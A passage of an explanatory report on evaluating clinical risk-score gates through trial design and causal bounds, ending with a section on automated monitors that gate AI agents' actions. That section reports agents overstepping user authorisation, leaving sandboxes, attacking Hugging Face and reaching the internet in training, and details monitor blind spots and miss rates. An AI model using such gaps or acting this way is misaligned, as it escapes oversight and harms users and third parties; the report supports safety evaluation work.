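The top row gives Chen and Oberst's own range. It includes 916, the number who survive without any score, so it can't show that the update is better than nothing. The middle row uses the main idea of *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Chen and Oberst also worked on. Suppose 10 of the 20 have sepsis, and 7 of those would survive without a flag. A correct flag can't make that worse, so at least 7 survive when flagged. Of the 10 without sepsis, 9 would survive without a flag. A false flag can't improve on that, so at most 9 survive when flagged.

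Chen and Oberst mention the assumption in the bottom row as a possible addition. With it, the update is clearly better than no score but still can't be ranked against the old version. The assumption is strong for a gate that leads to surgery or powerful drugs, because false flags can do real harm there.

Zhang and colleagues also revise the assumption about trust. They argue that greater trust in a score helps patients when its prediction is correct but hurts them when it is wrong, because staff are more likely to act on the wrong prediction. This assumption is more realistic, but it requires researchers to know the correct answer for everyone in the trial. That is feasible if a later diagnosis reveals the answer, but much harder if treatment can prevent the event that the score predicts.

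The trial's own data can refute several of these assumptions:

- **Trust.** Take patients for whom two trial versions gave the same correct prediction. If they did worse with the better-performing version, the assumption is false.
- **No flag, no effect.** Compare patients whom the score left unflagged with the same kind of patient in hospitals without it. If their outcomes differ, perhaps because nurses were busy with alerts or felt reassured by their absence, the assumption is false.
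- **Correct predictions do no harm.** Take patients for whom one version was right and another wrong. If they did better with the wrong one, the assumption is false.

Passing these tests does not prove that the assumptions hold. The tests compare averages, which can hide harm to some patients. Small trials may also fail to detect a violation of the assumptions, and a future version may behave differently from the versions in the trial.

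Chen and Oberst give a simulated example in which choosing the most accurate update would be a serious mistake. By their figures, one version was right for 62.5% of patients and another for 47.5%, but survival would be 48% with the first and 71% with the second. The more accurate version flagged the patients most likely to fall ill, whom a flag helped very little. They compare these patients to obvious cases that clinicians may already be watching.

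Zhang and colleagues tested both methods in a simulation based on records from an experiment with judges and bail. The outcome ran from 0 to 1 and combined court attendance with a penalty for requiring bail. The table gives the width of the resulting ranges.

| Change under study | People flagged | Width, Chen and Oberst | Width, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold after a trial that flagged 28% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.33 |
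| New score after the same trial | 46% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| First use, no earlier trial | 28% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| First use at a lower threshold, no earlier trial | 80% | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Every range included the true value, but even the narrowest was 0.12 wide. That is five times the reduction in events in COACH, one of the more successful trials, which was 2.4 percentage points, or 0.024 on the same scale. The method is therefore most useful for small updates, when the new version flags few patients whom the old one did not.

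The bottom two rows use only records from before any score was in use, and a silent run can supply the same kind of data. Hospitals can therefore calculate a range before the first trial, but it will be wide unless the gate flags very few people.

### When a changed decision can stand in for an outcome

Most of these methods don't measure the main outcome, so investigators need to know when a change in treatment is good enough evidence of benefit. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials measure an early outcome that correlates with the main one, but says that any secondary measure must be justified by reference to the main outcome. Correlation alone is a poor justification because doctors may give a treatment to healthier patients, who would have done better anyway.

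A changed decision can stand in for an outcome if randomised trials that measured the outcome have shown that the action works in patients like those who would get it only because of the gate. These patients may differ from the average flagged patient. For example, if a drug prevents a quarter of events, giving it to 100 patients with a 20% risk prevents five events. But if doctors already treat the sickest patients and the gate adds 100 patients with an 8% risk, treating them prevents two.

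The action must also reach patients in much the same form as in those trials. A prescription for a blood thinner is weak evidence of treatment if nobody knows whether patients took it, as was the case in the IMPROVE-DD trial. The hospital has to count the treatment that the gate takes away as well as the treatment it adds, and check that the flags don't draw staff away from other patients.

An extra dose of a proven anti-nausea drug comes close to meeting these conditions when the patient resembles those in the drug trials. Blood pressure treatment could meet them too, if patients keep taking the tablets. Early angiography for patients with a high GRACE score doesn't meet them, because the evidence that it helps these patients comes mainly from subgroup analyses. If a hospital performs more early angiographies after installing the GRACE gate, that is evidence that doctors follow the score.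 The hospital would still need to count deaths and heart attacks to know whether patients benefit.

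## Designing a trial of a gate

To compare deaths and heart attacks with and without a gate, investigators need two groups of patients who differ only in whether the score was in use. They can randomly assign patients, clinicians, wards or hospitals, or randomly choose the date each site starts using the score. The choice affects how many patients they need and how much others can trust the result.

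A comparison without random assignment can be biased in ways that are easy to miss. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 ward patients whose score had triggered an alert. It compared the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with those who were not. About 1.1% of the first group and 2.1% of the second had a cardiac arrest on the ward, or roughly 15 and 31 patients. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anybody came, would probably be counted in the second group, so the first group could do better even if the response achieved nothing. Random assignment at the moment of the alert avoids this problem because nobody has responded yet.

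### What to randomise

| What investigators randomise | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Most information per patient | The same clinicians treat both groups and may apply what they learn from the score to everybody |
| Clinicians | Each clinician works in only one way | Colleagues share patients |
| Wards or rooms | Suits a display that everyone nearby can see | Staff and patients move around |
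| Hospitals | Little contact between the groups | Few hospitals, which may differ from the start |
| Date of introduction (stepped wedge) | Every site gets the gate and serves as its own comparison | Care may change over time for other reasons |

Randomising clinicians works best when one doctor is clearly in charge of each patient. *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) randomised the attending physicians at an academic medical centre to test whether telling doctors that a patient was at high risk of dying led to more written notes about the patient's wishes for future care.

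Ward staff may be harder to separate into trial groups. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes a hospital where nurses spend most of the day on one unit, while doctors see patients on many. If investigators switched on a score in three units and left it off in three others, most nurses would work in only one group, but most doctors would work in both. The team therefore chose a stepped-wedge design, like that of COACH.

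In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients treated with the score arrive later than most patients treated without it. Analysts have to separate the effect of the score from everything else that changed in the meantime, which is hard if, for example, a new drug comes into use halfway through. The mix of patients can also shift, as it did in COACH.

A large number of patients can't make up for having few sites. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* looked back at the staggered introduction of a score at three South Korean hospitals, with 164,761 admissions, and reported 21% fewer cardiac arrests on the wards. But three hospitals can start in only six orders, so chance could make the score look effective as easily as it could the clot-risk calculator in the four Northwell hospitals.

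### The design effect

As in UKGRIS, patients who share a hospital or ward provide less information than the same number randomised individually. How much less depends on the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation in outcomes that lies between clusters such as wards or hospitals. The design effect is the factor by which a trial has to grow to make up for the lost information:

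design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the intracluster correlation. If each ward treats 50 patients and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so a trial that randomises wards needs almost twice as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

Recruiting more patients in the same clusters soon adds little, because a cluster can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent patients. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reported a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, about 409 per physician. If a trial of that size randomised the physicians and ρ were 0.01, the design effect would be 5.1, so the patients would provide as much information as about 3,100 randomised individually. With the same 39 physicians, recruiting more patients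 could never raise that number above 3,900.

Slightly underestimating ρ can leave a trial much too small. In UKGRIS, the English trial of the GRACE score, the confidence interval for cardiac events was more than twice as wide as expected from randomising the same patients individually. That implies a design effect of about 5, or a ρ of about 0.05 with 80 patients per cluster, so the trial's 3,050 patients provided about as much information as 600 randomised individually. *Evaluation of the impact of the GRACE risk score on the management* (Everett, Fox and colleagues, 2019), published before the trial ended, gives assumptions that correspond to a design effect below 1.1.

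### A COVID-19 score and a bedside display

Randomising individual patients avoids the design effect, but the same clinicians then treat patients in both groups. *Evaluating the Effect of a COVID-19 Predictive Model to Facilitate Discharge* (Major, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested a score that estimates whether a patient with COVID-19 will stay free of serious complications for the next four days. A green score meant that the patient might be ready to go home. At four New York hospitals, software showed staff either the score or the word "Hidden", depending on an internal patient number.

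The investigators had hoped that showing staff the score would shorten stays by half a day. Among 1,010 patients with at least one green score, the median stay after the first green score was 3.18 days when staff could see the score and 3.23 days when they could not.

Low use is a better explanation than spill-over between the groups. Doctors who see many green scores may learn what a low-risk patient looks like and discharge patients with hidden scores sooner too, but they can only learn from scores they look at. Of 22 hospital doctors at one site who regularly treated COVID-19, only five had added the score to their patient lists. The score also appeared in a summary report, but staff opened it only about four times per patient per week. Someone who checks each morning can see a change to green almost a day late, which is longer than the half-day the score was supposed to save.

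Major and colleagues considered randomising wards or clinicians, but the staff treating COVID-19 changed from week to week. The investigators could not define the groups in advance, and one patient's team might have included people from both. They randomised patients instead, which also meant that both groups were equally affected when stays became shorter as the surge eased.

The main analysis left out patients who died in hospital, received intensive care or never had a green score, which could have undone some of that balance. If showing the score affects who goes to intensive care, removing those patients makes the two groups less alike. It is safer to define the main group by what was known before staff could see a score, and to count everybody in it.

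The second trial randomised hospital rooms. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested CoMET on an 85-bed heart ward in Virginia. CoMET is a screen that shows how a patient's risk of sudden deterioration is changing. The protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (2021), divided the ward's 56 rooms into 14 clusters and redrew the assignments every two months. The guidance suggested that a nurse assess any patient whose score rose by two or more points within three hours, but staff did not have to respond.

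Across 10,422 inpatient visits, Keim-Malpass and colleagues found no difference in hours free of deterioration between beds with and without the display. But staff moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and sicker patients tended to move to beds that had it. The analysis left out what happened to patients after they moved.

Excluding patients who are moved between beds can make a display that has no effect look harmful. Suppose 5,000 patients are assigned to ordinary beds and 5,000 to beds with the display, and 250 in each group will deteriorate whichever bed they are in. Staff worry about 100 patients in ordinary beds and move them to beds with the display, where 40 of them deteriorate. If the analysis excludes these patients, 210 of the 4,900 left in the ordinary-bed group deteriorated, or 4.3%, compared with 5.0% in the display group.

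In the protocol, the investigators expected to lose 11% of patients from the main analysis because of room changes and redrawn assignments, and they enlarged the trial to compensate. Adding patients can replace the lost information but can't correct the imbalance that arises when staff choose who moves. The investigators could instead have analysed each patient in the group assigned to their first bed, which keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect. They could also have let the display follow patients when they moved, which amounts to randomising patients.

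Investigators can weigh the spill-over that occurs when patients are randomised individually against the larger sample needed when wards are randomised. If spill-over halves the difference between the groups, a trial needs four times as many patients, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. A design effect of 2 doubles the required number, so randomising wards then requires fewer patients only if spill-over would otherwise remove more than about 29% of the effect. Spill-over also makes the estimated effect too small however many patients take part, so investigators who need to know the size of the effect should be more willing to randomise wards.

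### How many patients a trial needs

To compare two event rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of patients in each arm (each of the two groups) is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the 1,000-patient example, the gate lowers the event rate from 10.0% to 9.7%, so the trial needs n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0876) / 0.003², or about 155,000 patients per arm. If investigators randomised hospitals with 1,000 patients each and ρ were 0.01, the design effect of 11 would raise this to about 1.7 million per arm.

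The number is so large because the gate changes nothing for most of these patients. Their events add random variation to both arms, which makes it harder to detect the three events per 1,000 that the gate prevents. Investigators can leave out many of these patients by randomising later, once they know whom the gate might affect.

| Who enters the comparison | Event rates | Patients per arm | Patients screened |
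|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 10.0% and 9.7% | 155,000 | 310,000 |
| Flagged patients | 26.7% and 25.7% | 30,000 | 202,000 |
| Flagged patients whom doctors don't plan to treat, with the flag shown or hidden | 20.0% and 17.5% | 3,800 | 64,000 |
| The same patients, with the treatment itself given or withheld | 20.0% and 15.0% | 900 | 15,000 |

The third row describes a trial of discordant cases. These make up 120 of every 1,000 patients, and 20% of them have the event. Staff follow the flag in half of these cases and the treatment prevents a quarter of events, so showing the flag lowers the rate to 17.5%. The trial needs roughly 7,600 patients, so it has to screen 7,600/0.12, or about 64,000.

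The trial in the last row is smaller still because it assigns the treatment directly, so its size doesn't depend on how often staff follow a flag. It can show whether these patients benefit from treatment, but a hospital would still need to find out how its staff respond to flags.

Investigators can convert a result from discordant cases into a hospital-wide effect by multiplying it by those cases' share of all patients. A fall of 2.5 points in 12% of patients, for example, is a fall of 0.3 points overall. This figure leaves out any effect on other patients, including those who lose treatment because of a low score if the trial did not randomise them too.

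### Recording the choice before showing the score

To identify discordant cases, investigators have to learn what the clinician would do without the score. The clinician enters a plan, and the software compares it with the score's recommendation. The software randomizes only the cases where the two differ, either showing the flag or withholding it.

Requiring doctors to write down a plan before they see the score can change the care that the trial is supposed to measure. They may think harder than usual, which leaves fewer errors that the score could help correct. In an emergency, even one extra minute of typing may be unacceptable. Doctors may also stick to their first plans, as perhaps happened in MARS-ED, or write careless ones, which was a risk in the Kano study.

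Investigators can often avoid asking clinicians whether they already plan to treat a flagged patient. If the treatment is a drug, the software can check the prescribing record and randomise only flagged patients who aren't already receiving it. Some of them would have received the drug an hour later anyway, which dilutes the measured effect, so the trial needs more patients, but nobody has to change how they work.

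### Discordant cases in breast cancer

The MINDACT trial used this design for a decision about chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. Doctors normally use features such as tumour size to judge the risk that the cancer will return. MammaPrint, a commercial test, instead measures the activity of 70 genes in the tumour. According to *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice*, the trial enrolled 6,693 patients in nine European countries between 2007 and 2011.

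According to *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions*, MINDACT patients at low risk by both the clinical and genetic estimates had no chemotherapy, and those at high risk by both had it. The investigators randomised the patients for whom the estimates disagreed. A standard calculator supplied the clinical estimate, so doctors did not have to record their own choice first. The drawback is that the trial compared the gene test with a formula from which doctors might have departed in some cases.

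The most important group was the 1,550 patients with a high clinical risk and a low genetic risk, who could avoid chemotherapy if the gene test was right. Among those who went without it, 94.7% were alive after five years with no spread of the cancer to distant organs. The test succeeded because the lower limit of the confidence interval (92.5% to 96.2%) was above 92%, the threshold the investigators had set in advance.

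That criterion does not use the random assignment. It shows that these patients did well without chemotherapy, but they might have done better with it. Patients assigned to chemotherapy did about 1.5 percentage points better, a difference that chance could explain. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* notes that the trial was too small to settle this comparison.

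*Recommendations from the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer for multigene testing* gives a hazard ratio of 0.65 for distant spread or death with chemotherapy, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.10. Without chemotherapy, 5.3% of patients had such an event. At that rate, the interval means that omitting chemotherapy could cause about 3.3 more events per 100 patients or prevent about 0.5. A doctor who would accept up to three extra events per 100 therefore can't be sure that the gene test meets that standard.

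Longer follow-up showed that the average hid a difference between age groups. After eight years, chemotherapy had improved survival without distant spread by 5.0 percentage points in patients aged 50 or younger, but did not improve it in older patients. A gate based on the gene test would therefore withhold a useful treatment from many younger patients.

The design still made the question much easier to study. The 1,550 patients were 23% of those enrolled, so if the investigators had randomly assigned every patient to one estimate or the other, a 1.5-point difference in this group would have changed the overall result by only about a third of a point.

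### Choosing outcomes and harms

A trial's main outcome should be something the action can change during follow-up. Length of stay was hard to change with the COVID-19 score because the score addressed only some of the reasons patients stay in hospital. Some nursing homes would not accept anyone who still tested positive, so a patient could have a green score for days and have nowhere to go. Only about half of the patients had COVID-19 as their main diagnosis, and the score did not account for the illnesses that had brought the rest to hospital.

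Investigators should also be careful with outcomes that depend on staff decisions. The main outcome in the CoMET trial counted an emergency transfer to intensive care as a deterioration, along with death, cardiac arrest, emergency surgery and emergency insertion of a breathing tube. If the display had led nurses to spot trouble early and transfer patients in time, those transfers would have counted against the display. Counting only deaths avoids this problem, but deaths are rarer, so the trial must be larger. One compromise is to use the combined outcome for the main test and report deaths separately, with their own interval.

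A gate can harm patients it never flags, so investigators need to count events in all patients, even when they randomise only discordant cases. They should also measure side effects of the added treatment and the time staff spend on false flags. Before the CoMET trial began, its investigators estimated from past records that each nurse would get about one alert every three shifts. If staff know which group each patient is in, people who don't know should judge subjective outcomes, such as whether a transfer was an emergency.

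### Margins for a gate that withholds care

The non-inferiority margin determines how much harm a gate that withholds care can do and still pass the trial. Investigators can limit the margin in two ways.

The first step in setting the margin is to estimate how much the withheld care achieves. Suppose full testing for chest pain prevents two heart attacks per 100 patients. With a margin of two extra heart attacks per 100 patients, a gate that lost the entire benefit of testing could pass. If investigators want the gate to preserve at least half of the benefit, the margin can't be more than one.

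The second is to ask what patients gain by avoiding the care. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* estimates that chemotherapy causes severe heart failure in about 0.5% of patients and acute leukaemia in another 0.5%. A patient who considers these as bad as their cancer spreading would accept up to about one extra case of spread per 100 patients to avoid them. The harm ratio behind a score's threshold comes from the same kind of judgement. To rule out an increase of more than one percentage point above a rate of 5%, a trial would need about 7,500 patients per arm if the true rates were equal.

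The margin should apply to the patients whose care the gate changes. Suppose 2% of patients with chest pain come to harm under usual care, and the investigators set a margin of one percentage point for all patients. About 3,100 patients per arm would be enough if the gate did no harm. But if only an extra 10% of patients go home because of the gate, their risk could rise from 2% to 10% while the overall rate rose by just 0.8 points, which is within the margin. Applying the same margin to those patients alone would detect that increase. The trial would still need about 3,100 of them per arm, and would have to screen about 62,000 patients to find them.

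Investigators also choose between an absolute margin and a relative one, such as the 20% increase in interval cancers that MASAI allowed. A 20% increase in a rare event adds very few patients, but the same margin permits many more extra cases if the event turns out to be more common than expected. An absolute margin can be too lenient when the event is rarer than expected. If only 1% of patients have the event instead of the expected 4%, a margin of one percentage point allows the risk to double.

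A trial without a margin can easily lead to an overconfident claim of safety. The COVID-19 score was meant to send patients home earlier, and Major and colleagues concluded that displaying the score was safe because adverse events did not differ significantly. Within 30 days of discharge, 20.9% of patients whose scores were visible had returned to hospital, compared with 18.0% of the others. The confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about one fewer return per 100 patients to seven more, an increase few doctors would have accepted in advance.

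### Records that can explain a null result

A trial that finds no benefit is far more useful if it shows which step between the score and the outcome failed. To make this possible, investigators can collect at least one measure of each step in both arms.

| Link | What to record | What a poor result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The software computes the score | Share of patients with a score, and when it was ready | Missing or late data |
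| Staff heed it | Who opened the score, for which patient and when | A display that people overlook |
| The decision changes | The plan before and after the flag, and the reason for declining advice | Advice that staff distrust or already follow |
| Staff carry out the decision | Time to the first dose, test or transfer | Too few staff or beds |
| The action alters the outcome | Events among flagged patients in each arm | A weak treatment, or flags for the wrong patients |

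The last row requires the software to calculate but hide scores in the comparison arm. The COVID-19 trial did this, which let the investigators compare patients with green scores in both arms. But its only record of use was a daily count of how often the software had prepared a score for display. Nobody could link those counts to a patient or a doctor, or tell whether anyone had scrolled far enough to see the score. Major and colleagues concluded that if a usable process measure doesn't exist, investigators should build one before the trial.

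UKGRIS allowed hospitals to note why they considered a recommended treatment unsuitable, and measured how often hospitals used the GRACE score during a run-in period. The CoMET investigators planned to record the time until staff first ordered blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids, or called the rapid response team. These times could show whether the display made staff act sooner, even if patients did no better.

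Process records can require extra work. For example, asking a doctor to explain every refused recommendation takes time and may pressure the doctor into accepting recommendations. Automatic records of clicks and orders avoid these problems and are available for both arms of the trial.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Hospitals often install a gate without a trial, and then can't easily take it away from half of their patients. They can still compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, as researchers could do for the New Jersey alerts. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. Suppose a gate flags everybody with a score of 60 or more, and the event rate approaches 20% just below 60 but drops to 17.5% just above it. The flag then appears to lower risk by 2.5 points for patients at the threshold. In symbols, for a score R and a threshold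 c, the method estimates:

β = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = c]

Here Y(1) is a patient's outcome if flagged and Y(0) is the outcome if not. The difference between them is the effect of the flag, whether or not staff acted on it, and the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. Patients with a score of 90 might benefit more or not at all.

The estimate is credible only if nothing else changes at the threshold. If a nurse who wants help can re-enter a patient's breathing rate until the score reaches 60, patients just above the threshold will differ from those just below. An unusual number of scores of exactly 60 would be a warning sign.

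The method needs a gate already in use, because otherwise staff treat patients on both sides of the threshold alike and there is no difference to measure. A silent run, in which nobody sees the score, can still serve as a check. If the event rate jumps at the threshold of 60 during that run, something other than the gate must be causing it.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this design to the Epic Deterioration Index, the score behind the New Jersey alerts, among 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The intervention lowered the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. That is a large effect, but the first two events depend on staff decisions. If alerts bring doctors to the bedside who would otherwise have come after a formal call, the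 number of calls falls even if patients are just as ill.

Hospitals also update their scores and thresholds, which breaks an assumption of the standard method. When developers retrain a score on recent patients, the outcome of one patient affects the scores of later ones, and a score of 60 in March may not mean the same as a score of 60 in September. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, propose a way round this in three steps:

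1. Recalculate each patient's risk under every version of the score and threshold used during the study.
2. Fit a model that relates outcomes to this whole set of risks, separately for patients whom the gate flagged and those whom it did not.
3. Use the model to predict each patient's outcome with and without the flag, and average the difference over patients close to the current threshold.

Updating the threshold can help researchers compare similar patients with and without the action. If the threshold rises from 10% to 15%, for example, patients with a 12% risk get the action before the change but not after it. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise hospitals to wait before the first update and to make small, infrequent changes, because frequent updates can reflect random noise.

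They tested the method only in simulations of heart disease prevention, where it had smaller errors than four alternatives. They report stable results with 3,000 patients, but the effects they simulated were large. In one case, a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by about 25 points. In another, the true difference in cardiovascular events was 9 points, and the estimate was 13, with an interval from 4 to 23. Judging by the width of that interval, detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take roughly 85,000 patients.

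The method also assumes that the kind of patient and the effect of the action stay the same throughout the study, but hospitals often update a score because their patients or treatments have changed. It therefore suits a hospital that adjusts its threshold to match the number of clinic places better than one that retrains its score because a new disease has arrived.

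## Automated monitors that gate what AI systems do

AI agents take far more actions than people can check, so Anthropic and OpenAI have built monitors to check them. In 2026, both companies published error rates for some of these monitors and a few figures on how the monitors change what agents do. Neither has published a reliable estimate of how much harm its monitors prevent.

### What a monitor reads

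The narrowest monitors read only the user's request. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, describes a Google DeepMind monitor of this kind for cyberattacks. A similar Anthropic monitor, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reads the request and the model's answer. Both monitors start with a probe, a small classifier that looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, and pass the cases it flags to a slower language model.

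An agent can also do harm through its actions, so the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads each proposed action before it runs. Anthropic describes the steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions with little potential for damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project. These never reach the classifier.
2. For other actions, the software sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of earlier commands.
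3. On a first pass, the classifier answers yes or no to blocking the action, without any reasoning.
4. If the answer is yes, the classifier looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and gives a final verdict.

Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, a version that was also given the explanations and results did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular one, the chosen version can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

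A monitor that checks actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents that work alone for hours or days and can reach a result nobody would approve through steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, but some of those actions have already run by the time it raises a flag.

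Reading everything closely takes a lot of compute, so developers run lighter checks first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of checks for the company's internal systems. The table draws on accounts in Diario TI's *OpenAI* and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| 0. Probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
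| 1. Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code in isolation to check evidence |
| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript compared with network logs and similar records |

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, accepts many false alarms, and relies on later layers to remove them. Its most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its programming agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

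OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. The company can then estimate how many problems the probes miss, which would otherwise be hard because nobody would examine unflagged cases. If the sample turned up three real problems in a month, the probes probably missed about 60.

### What happens after a flag

A monitor can allow an action, block it, refer it to a person or end the whole run. After repeated denials, Claude Code brings in the user or, if no user is present, ends the run. After the first release, Anthropic added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action must do it personally or leave auto mode.

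Codex works differently. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a mode in which the agent acts freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network. A second agent reviews any request to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so Auto-review did not check them.
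- 713 of the other 720 went ahead after review.
- Auto-review denied 7. In 4 of these cases, the agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped to ask the user.

OpenAI warns in its product documentation that Auto-review evaluates an action only when the agent requests permission to cross the sandbox boundary. Harmful actions inside the sandbox therefore never get a score, which is a failure at the first of the five links from score to outcome. A larger failure of this kind occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI, the incident began during internal cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran without its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

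OpenAI's sequence monitor for long-running agents can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm. In the wider internal system, the most urgent alerts usually reach security and training staff within 15 minutes. That may be soon enough to stop an intrusion that takes days, but not to stop an agent from uploading a confidential file.

Staff also have to be available to respond. Diario TI reports that at OpenAI, only alerts from the most advanced training runs can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other work go out during office hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI says it limits round-the-clock paging because of false alarms. It is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

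### Error rates on labelled cases

Developers usually test a monitor on cases already labelled harmful or harmless. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
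| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

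Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Across three types of attack, it also stopped 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection (instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file). The figure was 90.2% across all the types tested, including destructive deletions, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

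On another test, MonitoringBench, Auto-review caught 96.1% of runs, but a run counts as caught if Auto-review would have denied any action in it. For example, a run with five harmful actions counts as caught even if Auto-review blocks only the fourth, after the first three have already gone ahead.

False-alarm rates also depend on who decides what is harmless. OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may not be false alarms, because users approve some dangerous actions without reading them closely. Anthropic now puts the approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code at 97%, up from the 93% it gave in March. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do object when a decision seems worth their attention.

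BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand account of an outside stress test with far worse results. Across 128 invented scenarios, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that overstepped (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 that did not (20%). Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier because a fixed rule allowed them, but the classifier still missed 70% of the oversteps that did reach it. More than half of the actions in the test were oversteps, a far higher share than in ordinary use. Even so, the gap between 17% and 81% suggests that a miss rate from one set of cases is a poor guide to the miss rate on another.

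Testing on cases the developer has never seen gives a fairer result, for the same reason hospitals validate scores on new patients. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of simulated failures to learn from and withheld another. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it caught about half of the withheld cases it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

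### Replaying recorded incidents

OpenAI used a different kind of test to decide whether its staff could resume using a model that works alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model had misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added the sequence monitor. It then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again.

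The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it published no rates. The same incidents had shaped the safeguards, so the replay is closer to testing a risk score on the records used to build it than to external validation. A model's behavior also varies between runs, so some replays may have contained no unwanted action to catch.

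In one case the monitor missed, the model issued a command to kill every process it was permitted to kill on its machine. The command did no damage only because it happened to time out before taking effect, so a test that counted damage would not have revealed the miss.

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack with its expanded monitors running. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original attack, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after leaving the sandbox. This suggests that staff would have had time to act, but the replay covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about. It also can't show how many false alarms staff would have received in the same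 period.

A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The alert led OpenAI to pause this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment, although no one can say what the model would have done without the alert.

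OpenAI's account of its expanded system gives no detection rates. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described all such tests as proxies for behaviour in situations that nobody can test exhaustively and noted that models may recognise fixed tests as tests.

### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the rest:

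- 90 of the 100 harmful actions are flagged (100 × 0.9).
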